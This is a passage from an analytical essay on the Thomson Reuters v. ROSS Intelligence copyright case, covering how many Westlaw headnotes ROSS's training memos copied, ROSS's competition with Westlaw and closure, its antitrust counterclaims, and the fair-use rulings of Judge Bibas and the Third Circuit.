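ROSS's standard for the list was generous, but it still left off 5,367 headnotes. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS had thereby admitted that copyright could protect them. Bibas was willing to assume that ROSS had conceded something about how these headnotes compared with the opinions. But the list did not cover the memo questions, so it could not show that the drafters had copied the headnotes, or even whether the questions were closer to the headnotes or the opinions. He left all 5,367 for trial without examining them.

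The two batches can't safely be added together to show that ROSS copied about 8,200 headnotes that differ from the opinions. Nobody has yet compared the 5,367 with the memo questions for a ruling, and it is unclear how the batches relate. Frederiksen-Cross had found that the 2,830 were not near-quotations, so ROSS would presumably have left them off its list of near-quotations too, yet Bibas treats them as a separate batch. Thomson Reuters may have removed them before counting. Otherwise, ROSS must have listed some headnotes as near-quotations after its own expert had found that they weren't.

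### What the percentages measure

Depending on what one divides by what, the copying can look extensive or negligible:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2,243 ÷ 21,787 accused headnotes | 10% | How much of the claim about headnotes Bibas decided |
| 2,243 ÷ 25,000 memos | 9% | The share of memo questions that he found to be copied |
| 21,787 ÷ 25,000 memos | 87% | The share of memo questions that Thomson Reuters says ROSS's contractors copied |
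| 25,000 ÷ 28 million headnotes | 0.09% | The share of Westlaw's headnotes that ROSS used, if each memo used a different one |

The calculations that compare headnotes with memos assume that each headnote led to one memo, as the practice guides instructed. If drafters sometimes used one headnote for several memos, the 9% and 87% figures would be too low.

In its appeal brief, ROSS Intelligence puts the share of Westlaw's headnotes at 0.08% and compares it with the 0.4% of a program that Google copied in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). But 25,000 memos out of 28 million headnotes would be 0.089%. In a petition filed five months earlier, ROSS Intelligence (2025) gave the share as 0.076% of "over 28 million" headnotes, which fits the 21,787 accused headnotes if the total was nearer 28.7 million. ROSS may have rounded this percentage up for its brief and applied it to the larger number of memos. The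 difference hardly affects its argument, since both shares are tiny.

A small share of Westlaw could still make up a large share of the training data. If ROSS had bought only 1,000 memos, each based on a headnote, it would have used less than 0.004% of Westlaw's headnotes, but all its questions would have come from Westlaw. Bibas rejected ROSS's percentage as an answer to the copyright claim. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had treated copying 300 words from President Ford's memoirs as taking the heart of the book.

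The 9% has the opposite weakness, because readers can easily take it to mean that the other 91% of questions were original. ROSS's own brief suggests otherwise. In it, ROSS says that LegalEase "often" adapted questions from headnotes, but when it calculates the share of Westlaw involved, it counts "25,000 headnotes that ROSS used in the legal memoranda". ROSS had a reason to choose a high count, since even the highest possible number was a tiny part of Westlaw. But the figure is close to Thomson Reuters's 21,787 and agrees with the planners' rule of one memo for every headnote, so most of the questions probably started as headnotes. Only the three-way comparison can show how many kept the editor's wording.

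None of these percentages measures the amount of text, but the size of the memos allows a rough estimate. The public sample questions, including the one Bibas invented, are 12 to 19 words long. At 20 words each, 25,000 questions would be 500,000 words. The memos filled about 50,000 pages, or 15 million words at 300 words a page. The questions would then make up about 3% of the text, and the 2,243 that Bibas ruled on about 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was quotations from judges.

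The questions mattered more to the training than their length suggests. ROSS calculated its 27 features for pairs of questions and passages, so each question appeared in four to six training examples. The 2,243 copied questions would have appeared in about 9,000 to 13,500 of the 100,000 to 150,000 examples.

ROSS Intelligence argues that the ranked answers were as important as the questions, and that the memos' value did not depend on any specific headnote. Both claims are plausible. Removing one memo from the thousands used in training would barely change the model, but the same is true of almost any single item in a large training set. The small effect of removing one memo doesn't show that ROSS could have trained the engine without the questions as a whole.

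### What the count leaves out

The largest omission is the accused headnotes that are still undecided, at least 19,544 of the 21,787, including the 5,367 from ROSS's list. Many of the others probably follow the opinions closely. Bibas came to believe that even a headnote quoting a judge word for word can be original, but he did not rule that ROSS had infringed any such headnote. For those, a jury would need evidence other than the wording, such as records of which Westlaw pages the drafters opened.

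The count of 2,243 infringed headnotes may also fall. If Thomson Reuters seeks damages for individual headnotes, a jury will have to decide which of them its copyrights still cover. If it treats Westlaw as a single compilation instead, Bibas already considers the copyright valid. The jury's answer would change the number of infringed headnotes but not the amount of Westlaw text in the training data, because a question based on a headnote from 1910 still put Westlaw's wording there even if the copyright had expired.

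The count also excludes the 500 annotated opinions and the Key Number System. ROSS Intelligence says it never copied the Key Number System and that its training features came only from the memos. That doesn't fully answer the complaint about the topic labels in the memos' file names, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of questions with headnotes. On appeal, Montgomery-Reeves declined to consider whether the Key Number System is original, because ROSS had never challenged that in its appeal briefs.

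Finally, the count does not measure how many of the answers drafters found through Westlaw's links. The answers are passages in the judges' own words, so comparing texts would find no Westlaw text in them, even where a link led the drafter to the passage. Counting these answers would require checking each "great" passage against the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Montgomery-Reeves's phrase "most frequently" suggests that the two matched in more than half of the memos. If so, the memos contained over 12,500 passages that Westlaw's editors had already picked out, more than five times the number of headnotes Bibas counted.

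## How did ROSS compete with Westlaw, and why did it close?

ROSS showed its customers only quotations from opinions, not the memos or Westlaw headnotes. Beck (2016) describes a demonstration that summer at the Milwaukee law firm von Briesen & Roper, when the product covered only bankruptcy. Thomas Hamilton, a ROSS vice president, typed "When can student loans be discharged in bankruptcy in Arizona?", and the program retrieved passages from several rulings. ROSS Intelligence told the trial court that by January 2021 the service covered case law, statutes and regulations in all fifty states.

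Westlaw's subscribers got all of these too, along with headnotes, key numbers, synopses, law journals and treatises. In its complaint, Thomson Reuters alleged that ROSS also supplied case summaries, showed how later courts had treated a case, and let users look for cases with similar facts. ROSS denied the allegations without saying which part was wrong. It is unlikely to have been disputing the last part, since it told customers in its guide that the engine matched cases by their facts.

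At the appeal hearing in June 2026, Judge Bove pressed ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, on what made using ROSS so different from logging into Westlaw in the morning (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2026, hearing transcript). Davies conceded that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same". He added that there was no risk of the engine making things up, because ROSS only quoted judges. That distinguishes ROSS from a chatbot, but not from Westlaw, which also showed lawyers real opinions.

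### What did ROSS cost?

ROSS told the trial court that it charged less than $100 a month, "a tiny fraction of what Westlaw charges". But Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the Third Circuit, says that ROSS advertised against Westlaw at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, a phrase she takes from the court record.

They may be describing different years. In January 2017, the advisory firm Blue Hill Research published a study of ROSS that estimated how much law firms could earn by billing the time it saved. The estimates imply a price of $200 to $400 a month for each lawyer. LawSites' *ROSS Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Westlaw, LexisNexis, Study Finds* (2017) reports that a firm that billed all the saved time would earn up to $61,868 a year per lawyer, a quarter of which is $15,467. But Blue Hill Research's *ROSS Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence in Legal Research* (2017) gives $13,067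 as the most a firm could gain by billing a quarter of the time. The $2,400 difference is presumably a year's subscription, or $200 a month. The same calculation with the lowest estimates gives about $4,800 a year, or $400 a month.

If so, ROSS cut its price sharply before it closed. "In line with" could then accurately describe the earlier price and "less than $100" the later one, but Montgomery-Reeves does not date the document she quotes. Westlaw also sold many plans, so ROSS could have matched a cheap one while costing far less than an expensive one.

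### "ROSS or Westlaw?"

In its appeal brief, Thomson Reuters reproduces an advertisement in which, it says, ROSS asked "ROSS or Westlaw?" ROSS portrayed Westlaw's customers as stuck in multi-year contracts, with dozens of complicated plans, thousands of cases to filter and an outdated design. It offered them a monthly contract they could cancel at any time, full access from $69 a month, and a 14-day trial with no credit card required. ROSS also promoted its interface as "made for 2020", so it probably ran the advertisement near the end of its time in business.

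In 2017, ROSS still positioned its product as a supplement to existing search tools, according to Blue Hill. That made sense while the product covered only a few areas of law, since a firm could hardly cancel Westlaw for a service that couldn't answer a question about, say, a car accident. After ROSS extended its search to every practice area in 2018, it could present itself as a replacement.

Neither side seriously disputes that ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. According to Thomson Reuters, co-founder Andrew Arruda said ROSS hoped law firms would stop using Westlaw and start using ROSS. When Judge Restrepo asked at the hearing whether ROSS was a direct competitor, Davies replied, "It's a direct competitor, and that's great."

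It is harder to tell how well ROSS succeeded. Montgomery-Reeves says that some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS but doesn't say how many. Thomson Reuters cites testimony from Arruda and Tomas van der Heijden, ROSS's head of product and legal, about customers who cancelled Westlaw, but it redacts the testimony itself. Thomson Reuters's lawyer, Dale Cendali, told the judges that ROSS had admitted taking market share.

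That share must have been small. By ROSS's figures, American lawyers spend $8 billion a year on legal research software, and Westlaw has over 80% of the market for legal search platforms. Even if ROSS had signed up 10,000 lawyers at $69 a month, it would have earned about $8.3 million a year, or 0.1% of that spending.

ROSS Intelligence told the trial court that many potential customers, from solo practitioners to large firms, had turned it down. It said they liked the search engine but worried that its collection of opinions, which ROSS had pieced together from smaller suppliers, might be incomplete. They feared missing an old case, an unpublished opinion or a ruling from the previous week that the other side might find. ROSS said these customers "would always fall back on Westlaw".

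ROSS made this argument to show that Westlaw had an unfair advantage, so it had a reason to blame the collection rather than the search engine. But the worry is natural, because lawyers can tolerate a clumsy search tool more easily than a missing precedent.

### Was its search any better?

Blue Hill's study is the main published test of ROSS's search quality, and ROSS paid for it. Blue Hill recruited 16 experienced legal researchers who had little experience with bankruptcy law and had never used the tools it assigned them. It randomly divided them into four groups of four and gave everyone the same seven questions on federal bankruptcy law.

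One group could use only Boolean search on Westlaw or LexisNexis, and another could use only those services' plain-English search. The other two groups each had ROSS plus one of these methods. Blue Hill then examined the first 20 results of each search and scored their order by NDCG, a measure on which a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Measure | Boolean search | Plain-English search | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
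| Relevant cases found | about 31% | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Results that were relevant | 25.8% | about 33% | 37.9% |
| Ranking (NDCG) | about 0.27 | about 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Average research time per question | 52.3 minutes | 47.2 minutes | 36.5 minutes with Boolean search, 36.7 with plain-English search |

(The approximate figures follow from percentages that Blue Hill gives for ROSS's lead.)

ROSS found only slightly more of the relevant cases than the plain-English search that Westlaw and LexisNexis already offered. Its clearest advantage was in ranking. Blue Hill's summary makes this advantage look larger by reporting that ROSS's ranking score was 86.9% higher than the other tools'. That figure averages ROSS's 127.8% lead over Boolean search with its 46.1% lead over plain-English search, and only the 46.1% lead matters for a lawyer who already used plain-English search.

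In the comparison of research times, the researchers with ROSS could choose between two tools while the others had only one, so some of the ten or more minutes the ROSS group saved may have come from having a choice. Blue Hill designed the groups this way to model "the ideal use case identified by ROSS Intelligence".

Blue Hill's definition of relevance may also have helped ROSS. Blue Hill counted a case as relevant if at least one researcher cited it in an answer, and gave more weight to cases that several researchers cited. Half the researchers had ROSS, and Blue Hill noticed that they relied on it more as they went along. They were therefore likely to cite cases that ROSS had ranked highly, which would improve ROSS's score. The same could happen with the other tools, but the researchers using those were split between Westlaw and LexisNexis. Blue Hill calls its method conservative because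 it misses relevant cases that nobody cited. Missing those cases may lower every tool's score, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the tool that people used most.

LawSites pointed out that ROSS had commissioned the study and that bankruptcy was ROSS's "home turf", but it considered Blue Hill a respected independent firm and the results significant. Blue Hill concluded that tools like ROSS were a significant step in the evolution of legal research rather than a dramatic transformation.

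For the copyright case, the study's date matters more than any of this. In January 2017 ROSS still used IBM's Watson, and LegalEase's heavy use of Westlaw did not begin until that July. Blue Hill almost certainly tested an engine that ROSS had not yet trained on the bulk memos. The study's results therefore can't show how much the memos improved ROSS's search, or how the later engine compared with WestSearch Plus, Westlaw's own question-answering product.

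### How did Thomson Reuters find out about the memos?

Thomson Reuters found ROSS through LegalEase. According to its complaint, West constantly monitors how subscribers use Westlaw, and it investigated when LegalEase's activity jumped. It saw some accounts going through the Key Number System systematically, as if software were operating them. West cut LegalEase off in January 2018 and sued it in federal court in Minnesota later that year.

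It is not clear when West learned that LegalEase was working for ROSS. LegalEase did not name ROSS in its July 2017 interview, and Thomson Reuters says only that the customer was "later revealed" to be ROSS. But West must have suspected ROSS well before May 2020, because it subpoenaed ROSS's records during the Minnesota case.

The Minnesota case ended on 5 May 2020 with the injunction against LegalEase. The *Consent Judgment and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2020) contains no admission by LegalEase and mentions no payment, though the companies had also reached a private settlement.

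Thomson Reuters sued ROSS the next day, 6 May, and asked for damages and an injunction. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware wrote that Thomson Reuters sued when it found out. Thomson Reuters says it acted as soon as it learned how much ROSS had copied. By then, more than two years had passed since Thomson Reuters cut off LegalEase, and ROSS argued that the claim over LegalEase's contract came too late under California's two-year time limit.

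ROSS also objected to how Thomson Reuters had obtained its evidence. A court order in the Minnesota case protected the information that ROSS and LegalEase had handed over, and ROSS says Thomson Reuters relied on that information without first asking that court for permission. The consent judgment lets West keep copies of the documents despite the order, but it does not expressly let West use them to sue someone else.

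The order may help explain why Thomson Reuters was so vague about ROSS in its complaint, where it made most of its allegations "upon information and belief". At a hearing in November 2020, Chief Judge Leonard Stark asked whether Thomson Reuters was "just completely speculating" that ROSS had used its material. Its lawyer called this a "plausible inference", according to LawSites' *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down Under Pressure of Thomson Reuters* (2020). The inference proved correct, but ROSS had closed long before a court ruled on the copying.

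### The shutdown

ROSS's founders announced the closure on 11 December 2020. In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), they wrote that the company had stopped accepting new customers on 7 December and that the platform would be available until 31 January 2021. Starting in January, customers could export their saved research. ROSS promised to help them move to other services, including Fastcase, vLex and Casetext. LawSites reported that ROSS would lay off its staff.

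The company stayed in existence to fight the lawsuit. The founders wrote that ROSS had run out of money to operate but had insurance for its litigation costs. Arruda told LawSites that he hoped to return to legal research after the case, perhaps by licensing the technology.

### Why did ROSS run out of money?

In the announcement, the founders blamed the lawsuit. They wrote that litigation was expensive and that, with the case pending, ROSS had been "unable to raise another round of funding". In May, the day after Thomson Reuters sued, they had said the case was interfering with their chances of raising money or merging with another company.

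The explanation is plausible. An investor or buyer would have taken the risk that ROSS would lose its product, or owe a large sum, in a lawsuit brought by one of the biggest companies in its industry.

The founders' statement in May shows that ROSS already needed a new investor or a merger when the lawsuit began, though the lawsuit may have ended its chances of finding more money. According to LawSites, ROSS had raised $4.3 million in 2015 and $8.7 million in 2017. It had spent at least $2 million of this on opinions and memos, besides paying its staff in San Francisco and Toronto.

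In its 2025 appeal brief, ROSS Intelligence gives a slightly different reason, saying the lawsuit forced it to close its doors "to pay its lawyer fees". That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, where the founders said insurance covered those costs. ROSS may have had to pay some legal bills before the insurance took effect, or the policy may not have covered everything, but ROSS does not explain this in the brief.

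Thomson Reuters disputes that the lawsuit was to blame for the closure at all. In a footnote to its brief, it writes that "the reality is that ROSS's executives and an investor admitted", and redacts the rest. It cites three exhibits that the public cannot read. Commenting on the redactions, Xira noted that the missing words would seem to contain a different account of why ROSS closed.

In a January 2021 filing, ROSS told the court that customers had refused to rely on its collection of opinions, that even a large investment in its partnership with Fastcase had failed to convince them, and that it "never really had a chance". If that is true, ROSS was struggling to win customers before Thomson Reuters sued. The executives may have admitted something similar or something different.

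The public evidence is consistent with ROSS running short of money and then being unable to raise more because of the lawsuit. It does not show whether ROSS would have survived without the lawsuit. Testimony from someone who declined to invest in 2020 could help answer that, and the investor Thomson Reuters mentions may have been asked about it.

### The antitrust counterclaims

ROSS filed a counterclaim within days of announcing its shutdown, according to BetaKit, and amended it on 25 January 2021, six days before the platform went offline. ROSS accused Thomson Reuters of breaking federal antitrust law and California's unfair competition law.

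The main accusation was tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. ROSS argued that Westlaw was two products, a database of the law and a set of tools for searching it, and that customers needed the database because no other was as complete or as trusted. Thomson Reuters would not sell the database without the tools, so a company with a better search engine couldn't connect its engine to the best database, even if it was willing to pay. ROSS contrasted this with Fastcase and Casemaker, which sold their collections to competitors.

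ROSS also called the copyright case sham litigation, meaning a baseless lawsuit brought to hurt a competitor. It said the case was part of West's long history of using copyright against rivals. In 1998, for example, the Second Circuit ruled that West could not claim copyright in the page numbers it added to opinions. But in 1986, the Eighth Circuit had sided with West over the arrangement of opinions in its reporters.

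In April 2022 the trial court dismissed ROSS's sham-litigation claim but let its tying claim go ahead, according to LawSites' *In Westlaw ROSS Litigation, Judge Allows ROSS's Antitrust Case to Move Forward* (2022). The tying claim needed only a plausible theory to survive at that stage. To survive summary judgment, ROSS needed evidence, and Bibas (2024), in *Memorandum Opinion*, found that it did not have enough. He granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on 27 September 2024, which ended ROSS's counterclaims, according to LawSites' *Federal Court Dismisses ROSS Intelligence's Remaining Antitrust Claim Against Thomson Reuters* (2024).

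The ruling means that ROSS failed to prove illegal tying, but customers may still have preferred Westlaw's database, as ROSS claimed. A start-up can fail because customers prefer a competitor's larger collection, even if no one has broken antitrust law.

### The purchase of Casetext

Three years into the lawsuit, Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, another AI legal research company, for $650 million, 50 times the $13 million that ROSS had raised in its two funding rounds. Casetext was one of the three services that ROSS had recommended to its customers when it closed, so some of them may have become Thomson Reuters customers.

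ROSS Intelligence calls Casetext its main competitor and sees Thomson Reuters's purchase of it as part of a plan to keep AI rivals out of the market. According to ROSS's brief, Thomson Reuters first removed ROSS with the lawsuit, then bought Casetext, shut it down as an independent alternative, added its features to Westlaw and raised prices. ROSS cites no evidence in that passage for the price rise. It quotes a 2025 Semafor article to argue that Thomson Reuters's strategy for AI is to "build, buy, partner, or sue".

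At the appeal hearing, Davies said Thomson Reuters had spent a lot of money on Casetext, a company with "the same fundamental technology that we invented". Even if he was right about the technology, ROSS had been closed for more than two years when Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023, and the price it paid is poor evidence of what ROSS was worth in 2020.

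## Which of these facts decided the copyright case?

Two facts decided most of the case. Westlaw's editors choose which point of law each headnote states, and ROSS used headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. In her summary of the Third Circuit's holding, Montgomery-Reeves writes that Thomson Reuters's materials have a "creative spark" and that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using them for a "highly similar purpose".

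Some of the facts the companies fought hardest over had little effect on the outcome. A company can infringe copyright without knowing it, so what ROSS knew of LegalEase's methods did not affect whether it had infringed. According to Stevens & Lee, Thomson Reuters also argued that ROSS had acted in bad faith by obtaining the headnotes through LegalEase after being refused a licence. But in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court had already doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use, and Montgomery-Reeves leaves the refusal out of her account of the facts.

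### What Bibas first left to a jury

In September 2023 Bibas largely denied summary judgment because the companies disputed too many facts, as Jenner & Block notes.

In 2023, Judge Bibas believed that a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with that of the court opinion it summarized, so jurors would have had to compare the two.

They would also have had to decide what ROSS's AI had taken from the headnotes. A use of copyrighted work is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. Bibas wrote that ROSS's copying was transformative if the AI had only studied language patterns to find quotations from judges, but not if ROSS had used the headnotes to make its AI reproduce the editors' drafting.

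Bibas left the market effects to the jury too, including whether Thomson Reuters would have sold headnotes as training data. He even wanted jurors to consider whether the public would gain more from protecting the creator or the copier.

As the August 2024 trial approached, the judge reviewed the materials again and concluded that he should have decided more of the case himself rather than leaving it to a jury. Under *Google v. Oracle*, a judge ultimately decides whether a use is fair, although a jury may have to settle the underlying facts.

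| Issue | September 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the headnotes original? | It depends on how much they overlap with the opinions | Yes, because an editor chose what to include |
| Did ROSS have a new purpose? | It depends on what the AI learned from them | No, because ROSS was building a competing research tool |
| Did the copying harm a market? | It depends partly on whether Thomson Reuters would sell training data | ROSS failed to show that it would not |

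By 2025 Bibas accepted that the engine returned only judges' words, but he no longer thought this was enough for ROSS to win the argument over its purpose, as it might have been in 2023.

### Did the editors create anything?

Bibas explained his new view of originality by comparing an editor to a sculptor. Nobody can copyright a block of marble, but a sculptor creates a work by deciding what to cut away. An editor who picks one sentence from a long opinion likewise expresses a view about which point matters. On this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes the judge word for word is original. Bibas also found that Westlaw's headnotes as a whole are an original compilation, because editors selected and arranged them.

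The comparison to sculpture has limits, because a sculptor can carve countless figures from one block, while an opinion contains a limited number of rulings, which judges often mark with phrases such as "we hold". In *Feist*, the Supreme Court refused copyright to a telephone directory's white pages because listing people alphabetically took no creativity. Copying a sentence that begins "we hold" into a headnote is arguably closer to compiling that directory than to carving a statue.

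ROSS took this argument further, telling the Third Circuit that headnotes are not copyrightable at all (Law360, *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*, 2025). It argued that a sentence anyone may copy from an opinion doesn't become private property just because an editor has picked it out.

However, Bibas had picked the 2,243 headnotes because their wording differed from the opinions, so he did not need the sculptor comparison to rule on them. The editors had contributed words as well as a choice of subject. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to follow the court's language, but its guidelines leave room for judgment, and copyright requires very little creativity.

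### Could anyone have worded the headnotes differently?

ROSS's other argument relied on the merger doctrine. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, someone who owned all of those expressions would in effect own the idea, so courts treat such an expression as merged with the idea and let others copy it. Merger could plausibly apply to legal rules, because changing a word may change the rule.

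In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, rejected ROSS's merger defence, under which copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. He reasoned that there are many ways to express a point of law from an opinion. He also rejected three other defences, including one about stock elements that any work of a certain kind must contain.

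The Third Circuit affirmed. Dave Hansen criticized its decision within days in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). He wrote that the court "gets merger wrong" and does a disservice to fair use, and he hoped the case would end with "only three judges getting merger doctrine spectacularly wrong".

The criticism is most persuasive for short headnotes that state one simple rule. For example, the practice guide's Nevada headnote states that abandonment of property "may be inferred from acts done". A writer could change this to "In Nevada, an owner's conduct can show that the owner abandoned property", or "Nevada courts may infer from what owners do that they have given up their property", but any accurate version has to mention Nevada, abandonment and a conclusion drawn from conduct. A careful lawyer would probably also keep "inferred", the usual legal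 term. The editor of the 43-word headnote about causes of action had much more choice, because it combines several statements that could have been ordered or condensed in other ways.

Whether the idea and its expression merge depends largely on how the idea is defined. A writer has only a few good ways to state the single rule in the Nevada headnote, but two editors trying to cover everything worth knowing in the opinion could produce quite different sets of headnotes. Bibas's view of originality gives weight to the editor's choice among many possible points, while the merger argument starts after the editor has made that choice.

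Even so, merger doesn't help ROSS much with the 2,243 headnotes. In each of them, the editor's wording differed from the judge's, so there were at least two ways to express the point. Anyone could use the judge's wording, so a drafter could have based the question on that instead. Merger prevents one person from using copyright to control an idea, and Thomson Reuters could not control a rule that anyone could quote from the opinion.

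This answer doesn't work for headnotes that repeat the judge's words, because the editor's wording is then the same as the wording anyone is free to use. Merger could matter more for those headnotes if the claim that ROSS infringed them goes to trial.

### The four fair-use factors

Fair use is a defence, so ROSS had to prove it. Bibas found that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount taken favoured ROSS.

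#### Purpose

ROSS was a business, and Bibas found that it took the headnotes "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). According to the law firm Finnegan, he wrote that ROSS's engine "spits back relevant judicial opinions", much as Westlaw uses headnotes and key numbers to return a list of cases.

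Bibas relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which concerned Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Supreme Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served substantially the same purpose as the photograph, even though Warhol had altered the image. The Court decided *Warhol* four months before Bibas's first ruling, so he had the precedent available both times.

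On appeal, ROSS called its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). The panel found it only minimally transformative, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). That finding is slightly more favorable to ROSS than Bibas's view that the use was not transformative at all.

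The disagreement is partly about how broadly to describe the purpose of a use. Lawyers read headnotes to understand cases, while ROSS used them to make training examples. But the courts gave more weight to the aim that Westlaw and ROSS shared, which was to help lawyers find relevant law. Even the narrower purposes overlapped somewhat, since Thomson Reuters had also trained an AI search function on its headnotes.

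#### Nature of the work

ROSS won this factor because, as Bibas put it, headnotes are "not that creative". Copyright law protects novels and paintings more strongly than summaries of legal rulings. The editors' habit of following the court's language therefore helped ROSS here, even though it had not made the headnotes unoriginal. Bibas added that this factor rarely has much influence on the outcome.

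#### Amount taken

The deciding fact here was that no headnote reached ROSS's customers. Bibas considered how much of Westlaw's text ROSS had made available to the public as a possible substitute, and found that it had made none available.

#### Effect on the market

Bibas gave the most weight to the fair use factor on market effects. He considered the existing market for legal research services and a potential market for data to train legal AI.

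On the market for research services, ROSS lost because it meant to replace Westlaw. Having few customers didn't help ROSS, since courts also ask what would happen if many others did the same. Montgomery-Reeves's word "aspired" fits this reasoning because it describes ROSS's goal, not its success.

However, harm from competition differs from harm from copying. Firms that switched to ROSS got a search engine that contained no headnotes. If ROSS had trained an equally good engine on questions written from judicial opinions, Westlaw would have lost the same customers, and Thomson Reuters would have had no copyright claim. The copying harmed Westlaw's subscriptions only if it made ROSS's engine better, cheaper or available sooner.

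This problem doesn't arise in the market for training data, because the memos could directly replace a paid licence. Bibas thought it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, because harm to a potential market was enough. ROSS hadn't shown that the market did not exist or would not suffer.

But that argument can become circular. Every unauthorized copier avoids paying a fee, so if the missing fee always counts as harm, the copyright owner always wins this factor. Courts try to limit the problem by counting only lost fees in markets that copyright owners would normally develop. Whether training data was such a market for Thomson Reuters is debatable, because it refused to license headnotes to competitors such as ROSS but might have sold training data to other companies.

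Bibas also rejected ROSS's public interest argument, reasoning that the public has a right to the law but not to Thomson Reuters's analysis of it.

### Did it matter that no customer saw a headnote?

ROSS's strongest argument was that its copying was only an internal step. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) stresses that users would never see a headnote. This won ROSS the fair use factor on the amount taken. To win the factor on the purpose of the use as well, ROSS relied on three software cases in which courts found fair use.

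| Case | What the defendant copied | Why | Did customers receive the copied code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) | Code from Sega's games | To learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console | Almost none of it |
| *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) | The PlayStation's built-in software | To write a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer | No |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | About 11,500 lines of code from Java | To let programmers use familiar commands on Android phones | Yes |

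In 2023 Bibas thought that *Sega* and *Sony* might help ROSS. In 2025 he concluded that they did not, because both cases were about computer code, which is mainly functional, and the defendants had needed to copy the code to reach the ideas inside it.

The second reason is better. Accolade had to copy and translate machine code, which people can't readily understand, to find out how the console worked. A headnote is in plain English, so LegalEase's drafters could have read it to understand its point of law, then gone to the opinion and written their own question. ROSS's lawyer conceded on appeal that ROSS could have formulated its questions from the opinions.

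In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the law professor Sag (2025) objects that Google didn't strictly need to copy Java either, since "other smartphones ran without making life easy for Java programmers". He is right that "necessary" must mean something looser than "impossible without copying". Google could have invented new commands, but programmers would have had to learn them. By that looser standard, ROSS can argue that it needed the headnotes too, because writing 25,000 questions from scratch would have been slow.

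*Sony* offers ROSS some support on this point. The Ninth Circuit refused to penalize Connectix for choosing a method that involved more copying over a less efficient one that involved less. But both of Connectix's methods required copying Sony's code, while ROSS could have used a method that required no copying of headnotes, which makes its case weaker.

Bibas's distinction between code and text is harder to defend. Sag criticizes him for not discussing plagiarism detection tools or libraries that digitized books for text analysis, both of which copied ordinary writing. A court found it fair for a plagiarism checker to store students' essays and compare new ones with them. That ruling would be wrong if internal copying could be fair only for code.

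The better explanation is that those tools did a different job from the works they copied. A plagiarism checker doesn't replace reading a student's essay, and a word search across a million books doesn't replace reading a novel. But ROSS's engine helped lawyers find cases, as headnotes do. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the model's purpose mattered to the Third Circuit.

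Connectix doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because its program competed with the PlayStation console. But the Ninth Circuit called the program modestly transformative, since it let people play the games on a computer, and treated Connectix as a legitimate competitor. ROSS could make a similar claim for an engine that answered plain-English questions with exact passages. The two cases differ in degree, which helps explain why ROSS had a serious case even though it lost.

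In the hearing transcript published by the Third Circuit (2026), Davies began by saying that the court should reverse Bibas under another precedent, *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which it had decided on 7 April 2026. UpCodes publishes building codes online, including privately written technical standards that governments have made part of the law. The case supports the idea that access to the law can justify copying, but a headnote only describes the law, and ROSS could give people the law by showing them the opinion.

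The judges' questions at the hearing suggested that they found ROSS's purpose too close to Westlaw's. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that much of the argument concerned whether ROSS had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative.

### Why did other judges find AI training transformative?

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training generative AI on books was transformative. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the models behind Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many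 other circumstances.

These decisions are fairly easy to reconcile with ROSS's defeat on the question of purpose. A general chatbot can write emails, explain physics or fix a computer program, and a novel does none of these. ROSS's engine was mainly for legal search, which Westlaw already offered. The evidence of competition was also much stronger against ROSS. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* had little evidence that its models were replacing their books, while Thomson Reuters could point to an advertisement that presented customers with a choice between ROSS and Westlaw.

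The judges disagree more directly about licences. Bibas counted damage to a potential market for AI training data as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to treat lost fees for training licences as harm that copyright law protects against, and Chhabria thought the argument circular. If Bibas had taken their view, Thomson Reuters would have had to rely on harm to the market for research services. It might still have won, but the distinction between harm from competition and harm from copying would have mattered more.

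The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, supports authors and publishers against OpenAI in a brief. It argues that strong licensing markets for AI training now exist, that losing them counts as harm, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Evidence of real licence sales would make the argument about harm less circular, because a court could see what companies pay instead of imagining a market. ROSS took its training data years before most of these deals were made.

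### How far does the ruling reach?

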